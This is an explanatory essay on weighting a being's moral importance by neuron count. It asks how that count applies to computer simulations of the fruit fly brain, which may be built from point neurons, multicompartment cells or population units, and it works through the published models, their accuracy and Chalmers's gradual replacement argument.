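# Counting neurons in simulated brains of differing biological detail

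## Weighting by neuron count, and what a brain simulation contains

Moral weight is how much a being's welfare counts relative to that of a reference being, usually a human. Anyone choosing between helping chickens and helping people needs an estimate of it, at least implicitly. One proposal is to base the estimate on the number of neurons, the cells that carry signals through a nervous system. An animal with a tenth as many neurons as a human would then have a tenth of a human's moral weight. Most supporters treat this as a rough guide, and some as a stopgap until someone finds a better measure.

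They had living animals in mind, but neuroscientists also build computer simulations of nervous systems, including those of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Whether any such simulation has experiences or welfare is an open question. If one did, a person who weights animals by neuron count would presumably want to weight the simulation the same way. This would be difficult because a computer contains no neurons, only numbers that represent neurons, parts of neurons or whole groups of neurons, depending on how much biological detail the modellers included.

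### The rule, worked for a fly and a chicken

In its simplest form the neuron-based weight *w* is a ratio:

*w* = (neurons in the being) / (neurons in the reference being)

For the fly, the numerator is an exact count from one individual. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, reconstructed the brain of an adult female from electron microscope images and counted 139,255 neurons. The usual figure for a human brain is 86 billion. The ratio is about 0.0000016, or 1.6 millionths, so about 620,000 flies would have as many neurons as one human.

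The chicken comes from Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. A chicken has about 220 million neurons and a human about 390 times as many, so one unit of human welfare counts for as much as 390 units of chicken welfare. Suppose one option raises ten humans from six to eight on a ten-point welfare scale, and another does the same for 5,000 chickens. The humans gain 20 units. The chickens gain 10,000 of their own units, worth 10,000 / 390, or about 25.6 human ones, and the rule favours the chickens. (Shriver prints 12.82 and comes down for the humans, but that product leaves out the two-unit gain per bird.)

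The human neuron count in the denominator is less certain than the well-known figure of 86 billion suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces that figure to a study of four male brains, which supports an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and supports 61 to 73 billion. Across the full range, the fly's weight runs from 1.4 to 2.3 millionths of a human's. An error of that size is tolerable for most purposes, and it is tiny compared with the difference a change of modelling style can make.

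Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, suggests another version of the rule, which raises the neuron count to a power below one and so gives small brains more weight than their share of neurons. One could also count only the neurons in brain regions that produce pleasure and pain. The choice of region can matter a lot. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found that an African elephant had three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum. Nobody knows exactly which regions to pick, so the linear whole-brain ratio remains the usual choice.

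### Why anyone would count neurons

William MacAskill, Scott Alexander, and Budolfson and Spears have all suggested neuron counts as a rough guide, though Shriver notes that none of them thinks neurons directly determine moral weight. The measure appeals partly because neurons can be counted, and the resulting ranking of humans, chimpanzees, dogs, chickens and fruit flies roughly matches most people's intuitions. Elephants are an exception, since they have more neurons than humans. The measure still needs an argument to support it, and Shriver found so few in print that the report has to reconstruct them.

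One argument for weighting animals by neuron count is that animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent, and more intelligent animals matter more. Rethink Priorities doubts both claims. Large bodies need many neurons just for sensing and moving, regardless of how intelligent the animal is. Hardly anyone thinks that a child's pain counts for less because the child would score lower on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even lessen suffering, since a person who knows that a pain will soon end can often bear it better.

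Another argument is that extra neurons add extra experience, or make pleasure and pain stronger. The evidence comes mainly from human brain scans and is mixed. In one study, people with thicker cortex in a particular region were more sensitive to heat and cold pain, but studies of chronic pain more often find reduced volume in pain-related regions. In a 2013 study that Shriver describes, Wager and colleagues could tell from a scan with over 90% accuracy whether someone was in physical pain, but their method relied on a pattern of increased activity in some areas and decreased activity in others. These results offer limited guidance because neuron number varies much less among people than between species, as Shriver grants. An effect too small to find among humans might still appear when neuron counts differ by a factor of 390.

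The argument from thresholds is stronger. Feeling pain seems to require a representation of the body, a way of grading intensity and a link to behaviour. Each of these takes a minimum number of neurons, so a brain with more neurons might have more such capacities. But bees, with under a million neurons, learn flexibly, play, and recognise with one sense an object they first encountered with another. Rethink Priorities argues that if the capacities are what matters, testing for them makes more sense than inferring them from a neuron count.

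Rethink Priorities points out that weighting by neuron count assumes that information processing is what ultimately matters and that neuron count is an indicator of it. The indicator is loose, because how much a brain can process in a second also depends on the number of connections between its cells, how far and how fast signals travel, and how long a neuron must rest before it can fire again. Some of these factors favour small brains.

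Shriver describes a thought experiment in which a network's neuron count changes but its behavior does not. In a small network, one neuron drives another directly. That link is replaced with a chain of five extra neurons, each of which always fires when the one before it fires. The network still gives the same outputs for the same inputs, but a weight proportional to neuron count goes up, which Shriver finds implausible. Shriver grants some force to the reply that evolution, and the pruning of redundant cells during development, make neurons that contribute nothing unlikely in real animals. That reply only works for evolved brains, though, because someone writing a simulation can add such a chain in a few lines of code.

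Shriver recommends using neuron count as one of several contributors to an overall estimate, along with evidence of particular capacities such as certain kinds of learning. Using neuron count alone would still be better than giving animals no weight, which is standard practice in economics. Shriver also notes that the rule might in principle extend to artificial intelligence if neuron count is only a proxy for information-processing capacity, but does not develop the idea.

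### From neurons to a connectome

A neuron receives signals from other neurons, mostly on branches called dendrites. If the combined input crosses a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long fibre called the axon. The spike is the same however far the input exceeds the threshold. (Some invertebrate neurons signal without spikes.) At the end of the axon, the spike releases a chemical across a synapse, the junction with the next cell, making that cell either more or less likely to fire. Two neurons may share several synapses, which a diagram may show as a single connection.

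A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. Researchers make one by cutting a preserved brain into very thin slices, imaging each slice and tracing every cell from slice to slice. The *C. elegans* map dates from 1986 and covers 302 neurons. The fly map of Dorkenwald and colleagues covers 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, a magazine feature on fly simulations, describes this map as a table with about 139,000 rows and as many columns, in which each entry gives the strength of the link between two cells. Most entries are zero because most pairs of neurons share no synapse.

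A simulation needs more than a table like this. The table is a snapshot, so it doesn't show how connections change with experience, and the fly's map also leaves out electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells. Modellers have to rely on predictions of whether each synapse excites or inhibits its target. They must also write a rule for how each cell responds to its inputs, and this rule can be more or less detailed.

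### Points, compartments and populations

A simulation stores numbers called state variables, such as voltages, and updates them repeatedly as simulated time passes. A model unit is an element of the simulation with its own state, inputs and outputs. The represented neurons are the animal's cells that these units stand for.

The plainest unit for a single cell is the point neuron, which treats the whole neuron as a spot with no shape. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a staple of large simulations. It has one state variable, the voltage *u*, and one equation, which in its standard form is

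τ · d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*_rest) + *R* · *I*

Input current *I* raises the voltage, while the leak draws it back towards its resting value *u*_rest. The constants *R* and τ set how strongly and how quickly the voltage responds. When *u* crosses a threshold, the unit fires and *u* resets. A point neuron of this kind keeps the wiring and basic spiking but omits the cell's branches and its ion channels, the pores through which charge flows. It needs only 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond.

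A multicompartment model divides a neuron into connected pieces, each with its own voltage, and lets current flow between neighbours. Two to five pieces are probably enough for many purposes, though some models use thousands. The model captures events that happen in one branch and not another, but leaves out most of the chemistry inside the cell. It needs a lot of computation, because a single piece with realistic ion channels can take from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

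A population unit represents the average activity of a group of neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes models built from such units as replacing spike-by-spike simulation with a few collective state variables. *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations* (2025) cites an older example, the Wilson–Cowan model of the balance between excitation and inhibition. A population unit doesn't represent individual cells, so its activity doesn't show which neurons fired.

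### The animal, the model and the computer

Among animals, measures of brain size tend to rise together. Dorkenwald and colleagues give about 300 neurons and 10,000 synapses for *C. elegans*, 3,000 neurons and 500,000 synapses for a newly hatched fly larva, and 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses for the adult fly. The number of synapses per neuron rises from about 33 to about 390 across this series, but the three animals rank in the same order by neurons as by synapses. Brains with more neurons generally do more processing too. Someone who weights animals by neuron count can therefore be a little vague about what the count is meant to measure. Tomasik warns in an essay on Reducing Suffering that this correlation could fail to hold for minds in general.

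Simulations with the same number of neurons often differ in how much computation they use for each one. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites a model of mouse visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about 50,000 of them simulated in biophysical detail and the rest as points. Its builders also made a version with the same number of neurons, all simulated as points, and got consistent results. For a human brain, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, which the paper also cites, puts the computing power needed at anywhere from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. The range is this wide mostly because nobody knows how much detail is necessary.

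The number of neurons in a simulation may refer to the animal's cells, the model's units or the computer's operations. Zanichelli and colleagues refer to the animal's cells when they reserve the label "whole brain" for models that incorporate at least 90% of the target brain's neurons. Counting units can give a very different answer. For example, three hypothetical models of the same fly brain would have different numbers of units if one used point neurons, another had five compartments per cell, and the third had a single population unit for each of the 78 regions in Dorkenwald and colleagues' map.

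| Imaginary fly model | Represented neurons | Units | Weight by represented neurons | Weight by units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons | 139,255 | 139,255 | 1.6 millionths | 1.6 millionths |
| Five compartments per cell, each taken as a unit | 139,255 | 696,275 | 1.6 millionths | 8.1 millionths |
| One population unit per region | 139,255 | 78 | 1.6 millionths | 0.0009 millionths |

Operation counts are different again, because they depend on choices that have no counterpart in the animal. The Izhikevich model, a somewhat richer point neuron, needs 10 to 40 operations per millisecond when run coarsely and can need hundreds or thousands for higher accuracy or a smaller time step, even though it represents the same cell. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) describes a related ambiguity in forecasting how many AI minds there will be. A forecast can count individuals,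 computations or welfare, and the results can differ. A tally of computations also means little without some sense of what the numbers signify.

Which count a person should prefer depends on why they wanted to weight by neurons. Someone who took neurons as a proxy for information processing has some reason to count units or operations instead of the animal's cells. Someone who thinks that consciousness is a physical property of neural tissue, a view Shriver discusses as identity theory, may find nothing in a computer to count.

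## Point neurons: one unit for each cell

A point-neuron simulation represents each cell with one unit, so the number of units should equal the number of cells. The fruit fly is a natural case to check because researchers have simulated its whole brain this way several times. Most of these simulations are based on one model, which Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built from the fly connectome and described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024).

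### How the model works

Each of the model's 127,400 units has two state variables. One is the voltage *v*. The other, *g*, is the input that has arrived recently and not yet faded. They obey

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*_rest)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / τ

The upper line is the leaky integrate-and-fire equation given earlier, with *g* in place of *R* · *I* and *T* in place of τ. The resting value is −52 millivolts (mV) and *T* is 20 milliseconds. Inhibitory input makes *g* negative, which pushes the voltage down. The lower line makes *g* decay with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When *v* passes −45 mV, the unit fires, resets to −52 mV and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds.

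A spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the next unit, where it changes *g* by an amount *s*:

*s* = (number of synapses between the two cells) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV

The connectome supplies the number of synapses. Whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron depends on which chemical the sending neuron releases, and software predicts this from the microscope images. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* (Lin et al., 2024) reports that these predictions are correct for 94% of neurons. The voltages and time constants come from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons.

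Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 mV. They chose this value so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the tube through which a fly feeds. Solving the equations for a resting unit shows that, at this strength, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to deliver a spike at the same moment to make it fire.

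All 127,400 units share the same constants, so they differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit other units. Every unit also stays silent until it receives input, whereas a living brain has spontaneous activity.

### How its predictions fared

Shiu and colleagues tested the model on feeding and grooming. They drove a few sensory neurons, looked at which other units fired, and compared the result with experiments on real flies. They had tuned the synapse strength so that sugar would fire MN9, so some firing was expected. But it also depended on the wiring, because sugar fired MN9 in all 100 simulations with the real connection strengths and in only 1 of 100 when the strengths were randomly shuffled. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight could fire MN9 on their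 own.

In the largest test, the team genetically altered flies so that light would switch on one chosen type of cell, and repeated this for 106 cell types in the feeding region of the brain. The model predicted that 11 of the types would make MN9 fire, and switching on 10 of those 11 made real flies extend the proboscis. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 also made flies extend it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right about 92.

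Some of the other predictions were harder to guess. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9 unless the sugar signal was strong, and living flies behaved the same way. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same relay cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would drive the relay cell strongly, and imaging confirmed it.

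The model's predictions agreed with experiment in 91% of 164 cases, or 84% without the light-activation test. Raising or lowering the synapse strength by 30% reduced the accuracy only to 88% or 85%, respectively. The failures are mostly consistent with the model's known simplifications. An inhibitory cell called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, probably by silencing another inhibitory cell, but no cell in the model fires at rest, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another cell, Usnea, seems to work through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

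Shiu and colleagues do not trust the model's absolute firing rates and interpret only the differences between conditions. Their tests are good evidence about which cells pass signals to which in two small circuits, but much weaker evidence that any particular unit fires as its cell would.

### Why the fly's neuron count varies

The model has 127,400 units, but Dorkenwald and colleagues counted 139,255 neurons in the same brain. The counts differ mostly because the model used an earlier version of the data. Software traces the cells, people correct its mistakes (proofreading), and the project releases numbered versions as the work goes on. Shiu and colleagues used version 630. Lin and colleagues explain that in that version the central brain was complete, but the optic lobes, which process vision, were only about 80% done. Most of the missing cells were photoreceptors. Version 783 completed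 the optic lobes and brought the total to 139,255. The higher count raised the fly's neuron-based weight by 9%, from 1.48 to 1.62 millionths of a human's.

Simulations built from the completed map still differ slightly in neuron count. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (Liew, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 138,639 neurons to simulate how the fly's visual system responds to bars at different angles. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) used 139,248. The missing cells may have no recorded connections, in which case a modeller can drop them without affecting the others. The difference changes the weight by less than half a percent.

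Adding the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, makes a bigger difference. It contains the motor neurons for the legs. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated the brain and nerve cord of another female with 172,433 units and kept all of Shiu and colleagues' constants. That count gives a weight of 2.01 millionths. However, the denominator of 86 billion counts only neurons in the human brain, so a fair ratio would either leave out the fly's nerve cord or add the human spinal cord.

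Not all of the 172,433 units are neurons. Minnick and colleagues simulated everything in the connectome's list of connections, which includes 6,281 glia (the nervous system's support cells), 83 pieces of trachea (the tubes that carry air through an insect's body) and 40 objects marked as not being neurons. These units follow the same equations as the rest and produce 0.003% of the spikes. Removing them leaves 166,029 units.

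The male total, about 166,700 units, comes from *FPGAFly*, in which Ye (2026) simulated a male fly's brain and nerve cord on one chip. It is 0.4% higher than the female total excluding non-neuronal units. Dorkenwald and colleagues mention known differences between male and female fly brains, but one cannot tell from two animals mapped by different teams how much of this small gap is due to sex.

| Simulation | Units | Nervous system | Weight, in millionths of a human's |
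|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | 127,400 | Female brain, optic lobes incomplete | 1.48 |
| Liew and colleagues | 138,639 | Same brain, later version | 1.61 |
| Asis | 139,248 | Same brain, later version | 1.62 |
| Minnick and colleagues, neurons only | 166,029 | Another female, brain and nerve cord | 1.93 |
| Ye | 166,700 | Male, brain and nerve cord | 1.94 |
| Minnick and colleagues, all units | 172,433 | Another female, brain and nerve cord | 2.01 |

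The highest weight is 35% above the lowest, a smaller spread than the one caused by uncertainty about the human average. But the differences between simulations can be avoided by counting only neurons, using the completed map, and comparing brains only with other brains.

### An inventory of Eon Systems' fly

A simulated animal usually contains more than a brain model. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a fly that walks towards food in a virtual arena, stops to groom when dust builds up on it, and then eats. The company, whose team includes Shiu, presents the fly as a combination of existing parts, only some of which represent neurons.

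The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model, now with about 140,000 units. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation with 87 joints. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. Touching food activates the fly's taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in its antennae. The team chose by hand how strongly each event drives these neurons.

The software takes its output from only a few cells. DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, aDN1 controls grooming and MN9 controls feeding. Most of these are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. The activity of the few selected cells adjusts controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, that determine how the legs move. Eon Systems compares this to predicting what a car will do from its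 steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine.

Neither the body nor the controllers add to the neuron count. The controllers do the work of a real fly's nerve cord, but no part of them represents a particular nerve-cord cell. The controllers also make the simulated fly's behavior a poor guide to how much its brain model contributes. Minnick and colleagues cite a case in which a trained decoder allowed a worm's connectome to make a fly's body walk.

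Some of the fly's visual neurons have two units each. The main brain model already has units for the cells of the visual system, but Eon Systems also runs a separate model of the fly's motion vision, which covers 64 cell types and tens of thousands of neurons, and copies its activity into the matching units of the main model. The company doesn't say how many cells are modeled twice. If it were 40,000, the simulated fly would have 180,000 units but still represent 140,000 neurons. Its weight would be 2.1 millionths counting units and 1.6 millionths counting neurons.

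There seems to be little reason for the duplicates to add weight. A unit that receives copied activity fires because its double was active, much like the neurons in Shriver's chain, each of which fires whenever the one before it does. Eon Systems calls the copied activity somewhat "decorative" because it currently has little effect on what the fly does. Someone who counts units could reply that the two sets have different jobs. The visual model works out the response to an image and the main model passes it on to the rest of the brain, but in the animal one cell does both.

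### Neurons that never fire

In any one run, most units in these models don't fire. When Shiu and colleagues drove the sugar-sensing neurons at 10 spikes per second, 45 of the 127,400 units fired. At 200 spikes per second, 455 fired, or 0.36%. In Minnick and colleagues' larger network, 6,775 units, or about 4%, fired after a pulse of odor. If only active units counted, the weight of Shiu and colleagues' fly would fall from 1.48 millionths to at most 0.005 millionths, not much more than the 0.0035 millionths that *C. elegans* gets for its 302 neurons.

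There is a reasonable case for ignoring the silent units, because units in this model affect each other only through spikes. Deleting the 126,945 units that stayed silent throughout the run would not change how the other 455 fired, given the same input. In a living brain, however, a silent cell may still influence its neighbours, for example by passing current through an electrical synapse.

But people who weight animals by neuron count include an animal's silent neurons too. The 86 billion in the denominator covers every neuron in the human brain, whether or not it is active. In real fly brains, too, only 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells, which encode smells, respond to any given odor. A count of active units would also change from moment to moment, so the same simulated fly would matter ten times as much while tasting strong sugar as while tasting weak sugar.

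Units that are silent in one run may also be needed in another. At matched strengths, sugar activates 377 neurons in the model and water activates 391, but only 250 respond to both. A weight for the fly as a whole, rather than for one moment of the simulation, should include every neuron that responds to either. A sensible rule would be to count a unit if some input the simulation can receive would make it fire. Shiu and colleagues can activate any unit, so all of theirs qualify. Eon Systems' fly has only a few senses, and units that none of them can activate will stay silent however long the simulation runs, so the case for counting those units is weak.

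Minnick and colleagues tested how much a simulated fly depends on having all its neurons. With the network intact, the fly found all three odor sources in an arena. After losing a random 20% of its neurons, it still found 2.5 on average. After losing just the 1% of neurons with the most synapses, it found none, largely because its legs stopped working. A rule that gives every neuron the same weight does not reflect this difference, since it would lower the fly's weight by about a fifth in the first case and by only 1% in the second.

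### The gradual replacement argument

The best-known argument for counting a unit in a computer as much as a living cell comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he imagines replacing one neuron in a person's brain with a silicon chip that performs "precisely the same local function". The chip responds to incoming signals just as the neuron did, so the rest of the brain carries on as before. He then imagines replacing neighbouring neurons one by one until only chips remain, with no change in the person's behavior at any stage.

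If the all-silicon brain has no experiences, consciousness must have disappeared somewhere along the way. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch off an entire field of experience, a jump unlike anything else in the laws of nature. If it faded, at some stage the person, watching a basketball game, would insist that the players' uniforms are bright red while seeing only a pale pink. This person would be thinking clearly but would be wrong about all their experiences. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that the silicon brain has the same experiences as the original.

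If so, the two brains presumably have the same welfare and the same moral weight. They also have the same number of parts. Someone who counts each neuron in the original as one should therefore count each chip in the replacement as one. This step needs an extra assumption, because Chalmers's argument is about what a brain experiences, not how much its experiences count. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a half-replaced brain might have experiences of the same quality but in a smaller quantity.

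Mogensen also argues that Chalmers overlooks the possibility that an experience just is a pattern of activity across a whole brain of living tissue. If so, partway through the replacement it would be unclear whether the mixture of cells and chips was still a brain, just as it can be unclear whether a few grains of sand are still a heap. There would then be no definite answer to whether the person was conscious, and nobody would definitely be having faded experiences and misreporting them. This reply depends on consciousness having borderline cases, which Chalmers and many other philosophers find hard to accept.

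For simulated flies, the more pressing question is whether the units meet Chalmers's condition. He requires the replacement to have the same functional organization as the original: the same number of parts, the same range of states for each part, and the same rules for how each state depends on the others. This organization has to be described in enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description is probably detailed enough, but adds that if glia matter to how the brain works, chips will have to replace them too. Zanichelli and colleagues use a similar test to distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

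The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that any chip could meet the condition. According to the essay *Digital people*, he points out that neurons do far more than switch each other on and off. They also take part in the diffusion of small molecules, respond to blood flow, and change as genes inside them become more or less active. He argues that a brain that gradually lost all this would behave more and more differently. *Digital people* replies that a computer simulation, unlike a chip wired into a living brain, could include these processes in as much detail as necessary. This may be true in principle, but the existing fly models include very few of them.

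### Do the units do the cells' work?

Some omissions might be harmless, if they did not change a cell's effect on the rest of the brain. Minnick and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, because they left the model's constants unchanged and recorded what went wrong. They stimulated 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew from experiments, and seven met the criteria the team had written down in advance.

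The clearest failure involves electrical coupling. When something looms over a fly, a large cell called the giant fiber fires and triggers a jump. In the simulation, the cells that detect looming objects make the giant fiber fire, but it does not activate the jump muscle's motor neuron. In a real fly, both electrical and chemical synapses connect the giant fiber to this motor neuron, but the connectome records only 13 chemical synapses between them. The motor neuron responded only after Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand on each side, equivalent to 104 or more synapses.

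The simulation also gets smell wrong, for a related reason. Some cells in the antennal lobe, where the brain first processes odors, excite their neighbors partly through electrical synapses. The simulation treats them as making full-strength chemical connections, which causes runaway activity. Any odor activates about 68% of the Kenyon cells, and they keep firing after the odor has gone. The two APL neurons excite the Kenyon cells in the simulation, instead of inhibiting them as in a real fly, because the software predicted the wrong neurotransmitter for them.

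The models also lack modulation, the slower chemical influence that makes a hungry fly respond to sugar differently from a full one. Shiu and colleagues treat a neuron that releases dopamine as an ordinary excitatory cell. When they blocked neuropeptide processing in the Usnea cells of living flies, this had the same effect on feeding as silencing the cells, so neuropeptide signalling may be most of what some neurons contribute. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models in general still largely omit modulation.

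A real fly learns to avoid an odor that accompanies an electric shock, but the model of Shiu and colleagues cannot learn this because its synapses have fixed strengths. Asis added plasticity, the ability of synapses to change, by hand. The new rule weakens a synapse from a Kenyon cell to an output neuron if dopamine arrives while the Kenyon cell is firing, and it applies to 18,674 connections. The model has no sense of pain, so Asis delivered the punishment by driving 12 dopamine neurons directly. Asis also had to reverse the effect of 44 cells in the antennal lobe that caused problems, and make the connections that carry odor signals to the Kenyon cells eight times stronger.

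With these changes, the model learned. After 30 pairings of an odor with punishment, the neurons that promote approach responded to that odor at 0.3 spikes per second instead of 11.3, while their response to another odor changed little. The model then learned to avoid the other odor about 85% as well as an untrained model would, and kept 88% of what it had learned about the first. Although the changes made the units more like their cells in one respect, the altered model fully reproduced only 8 of 13 benchmark results from Shiu and colleagues.

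The neuron count is 139,248 whether Asis's learning rule is on or off. Weighting by neuron count therefore treats a simulated fly that can learn from punishment the same as one that cannot, although many people would think this ability matters to whether the fly has welfare at all.

The effect of leaving out dendrites is harder to judge, because the connectome models have no version with dendrites to compare against. In a point neuron, a synapse at the tip of a long branch has the same effect as one close to where spikes begin. Minnick and colleagues note that in a real cell the strength of a connection depends on the location of its synapses as well as their number.

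These units are therefore not adequate replacements by Chalmers's standard. If someone swapped a living fly's neurons for chips that ran these equations, the fly would lose its escape jump and its ability to learn about smells, so the argument would fail long before the last neuron was replaced. The units may still deserve some weight, but the replacement argument cannot establish that they deserve a neuron's full weight.

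The model's 91% accuracy is the share of its predictions that were correct, on matters such as which cells respond to sugar and whether the proboscis moves. It doesn't measure how much of a cell's function a unit preserves, and none of these studies offers a measure that does, so multiplying the weight by 91% is not a sound way to discount it. The replacement argument is more useful for setting an upper limit. A perfect replacement for the fly's brain would have the fly's own weight, 1.6 millionths of a human's, and there is no obvious reason why a unit that does less than its cell should count for more than the cell.

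## Multicompartment neurons: one cell or many parts

The fly simulations leave out dendrites, which multicompartment models include. A detailed model can have hundreds of compartments per cell. Someone who weights a simulation by its number of units must decide whether a cell with 200 compartments counts once or 200 times.

### Cutting up a cell

A compartment is a short piece of a cell in which the model treats the voltage as uniform. Wilfrid Rall introduced compartmental models in the 1960s, as Amsalem, Eyal and colleagues recount in *An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models* (2020). Rall wanted to know why the voltage signals that synapses produce in the cell bodies of motor neurons vary so much in shape. He showed that the shape depends partly on how far the synapse is from the cell body, because a signal changes shape as it travels along a dendrite. Most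 researchers had put the variation down to differences between the synapses.

Each compartment *j* has its own voltage *V*_j, which in the standard form of the model obeys

*C*_j · d*V*_j/d*t* = *I*_syn − *I*_mem + Σ *g*_jk · (*V*_k − *V*_j)

*C*_j is the compartment's capacitance, or how much charge it takes to change its voltage. *I*_syn is the current that enters at synapses, and *I*_mem is the current that leaves through the membrane, either as a leak or through ion channels. The sum runs over the neighbouring compartments *k*. Current flows from higher to lower voltage between neighbours, and *g*_jk sets how easily it flows. If there are no neighbours and the membrane only leaks, this becomes the point-neuron equation.

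If a modeller cuts every compartment in two, each half has half the membrane, and so half the capacitance and half the ion channels. The centres of neighbouring compartments are now half as far apart, so the conductance *g* between them doubles. The simulated cell has the same shape, membrane and channels as before, but twice as many compartments.

Dividing a dendrite into more compartments makes the simulation more accurate, but the improvement soon becomes negligible. The length constant is the distance over which a steady voltage in a very long dendrite falls to 37% of its starting value. In an unbranched dendrite that is one length constant long and has no voltage-sensitive channels, the exact fraction of a steady voltage at one end that reaches the other is 1/cosh(1), or 64.8%. A model with one compartment gives 66.7%, two give 65.3%, five give 64.9% and ten give 64.8%. A hundred compartments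 would also give 64.8%, but with ten times as many units to count. Amsalem and colleagues found a similar limit in a far more complicated cell, where compartments shorter than a tenth of a length constant did not improve spike timing.

Linssen and Koene point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025) that there are no well-established rules for what counts as accurate enough. This makes it hard to base the count on the smallest number of compartments that is accurate enough. The error grows gradually as modellers remove compartments, and how many they can remove depends on the inputs they test.

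Dividing a simulation's compartments by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain also compares two different things, because a living brain has no compartments. A compartment model of the human brain would supply a matching total, but the simulation's weight would then depend on two modellers' choices instead of one.

### A cell with 642 compartments, or 50

Amsalem and colleagues devised a way to simplify detailed neuron models and tested it on a model of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. Pyramidal cells are the main type of neuron in the mammalian forebrain. The method replaces each branching dendrite with one unbranched cylinder, chosen so that a steady current at the far tip has the same effect on the cell body. It then moves each synapse to the point on the cylinder that preserves the synapse's effect on the cell body. The original model had nine dendrites, and the method reduced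 it from 642 compartments to 50.

Both versions had 10,000 synapses and received the same random input. The original fired 11.8 times per second and the simplified version 11.3 times. They scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 means every spike in one version coincides with a spike in the other. The simplified cell could still produce a long calcium spike in its main dendrite. It still responded differently to synapses activated in order from tip to cell body than to the same synapses in reverse order.

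The simplified cell matched the original poorly when the cell fired slowly and its synapses had NMDA receptors, which let in more current when the membrane around them is already excited. Branches that had separate voltages in the original also shared a single voltage close to their average in the simplified cell, so a sodium spike confined to one small branch would disappear. Amsalem and colleagues advise anyone who needs such local events to model the whole dendritic tree.

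Counting compartments would cut this cell's weight by 92%, although its firing rate fell by only 4% and most of its spikes kept their timing.

### Processors inside a neuron

Losing local events matters more if the branches of a dendrite do some processing of their own. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, found evidence that they do. They took a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, activated dozens of synapses spread across its dendrites, and recorded how fast it fired. A simple formula predicted the result:

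firing rate = *g*(Σ *a*_i · *s*(*x*_i))

Here *x*_i is the input to branch *i*, and *a*_i is the branch's influence on the cell body. The function *s* is S-shaped, so a weak input has little effect, a moderate one has much more, and a very strong one adds little beyond that. The function *g* converts the total into a firing rate. The branches are the cell's several dozen long, thin end branches. Each acts as a functional subunit, meaning that it transforms its own input before passing it on.

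A point neuron responds only to its total input, but in this formula the output also depends on how the input is distributed across branches. Suppose *s* turns 10 units of input into 2 and 20 units into 12. Twenty units on one branch then contribute 12, while 20 units split evenly between two equally influential branches contribute only 4. In later experiments on pyramidal neurons from rat cortex, nearby inputs on one thin branch likewise combined in an S-shaped way, while inputs on different branches simply added.

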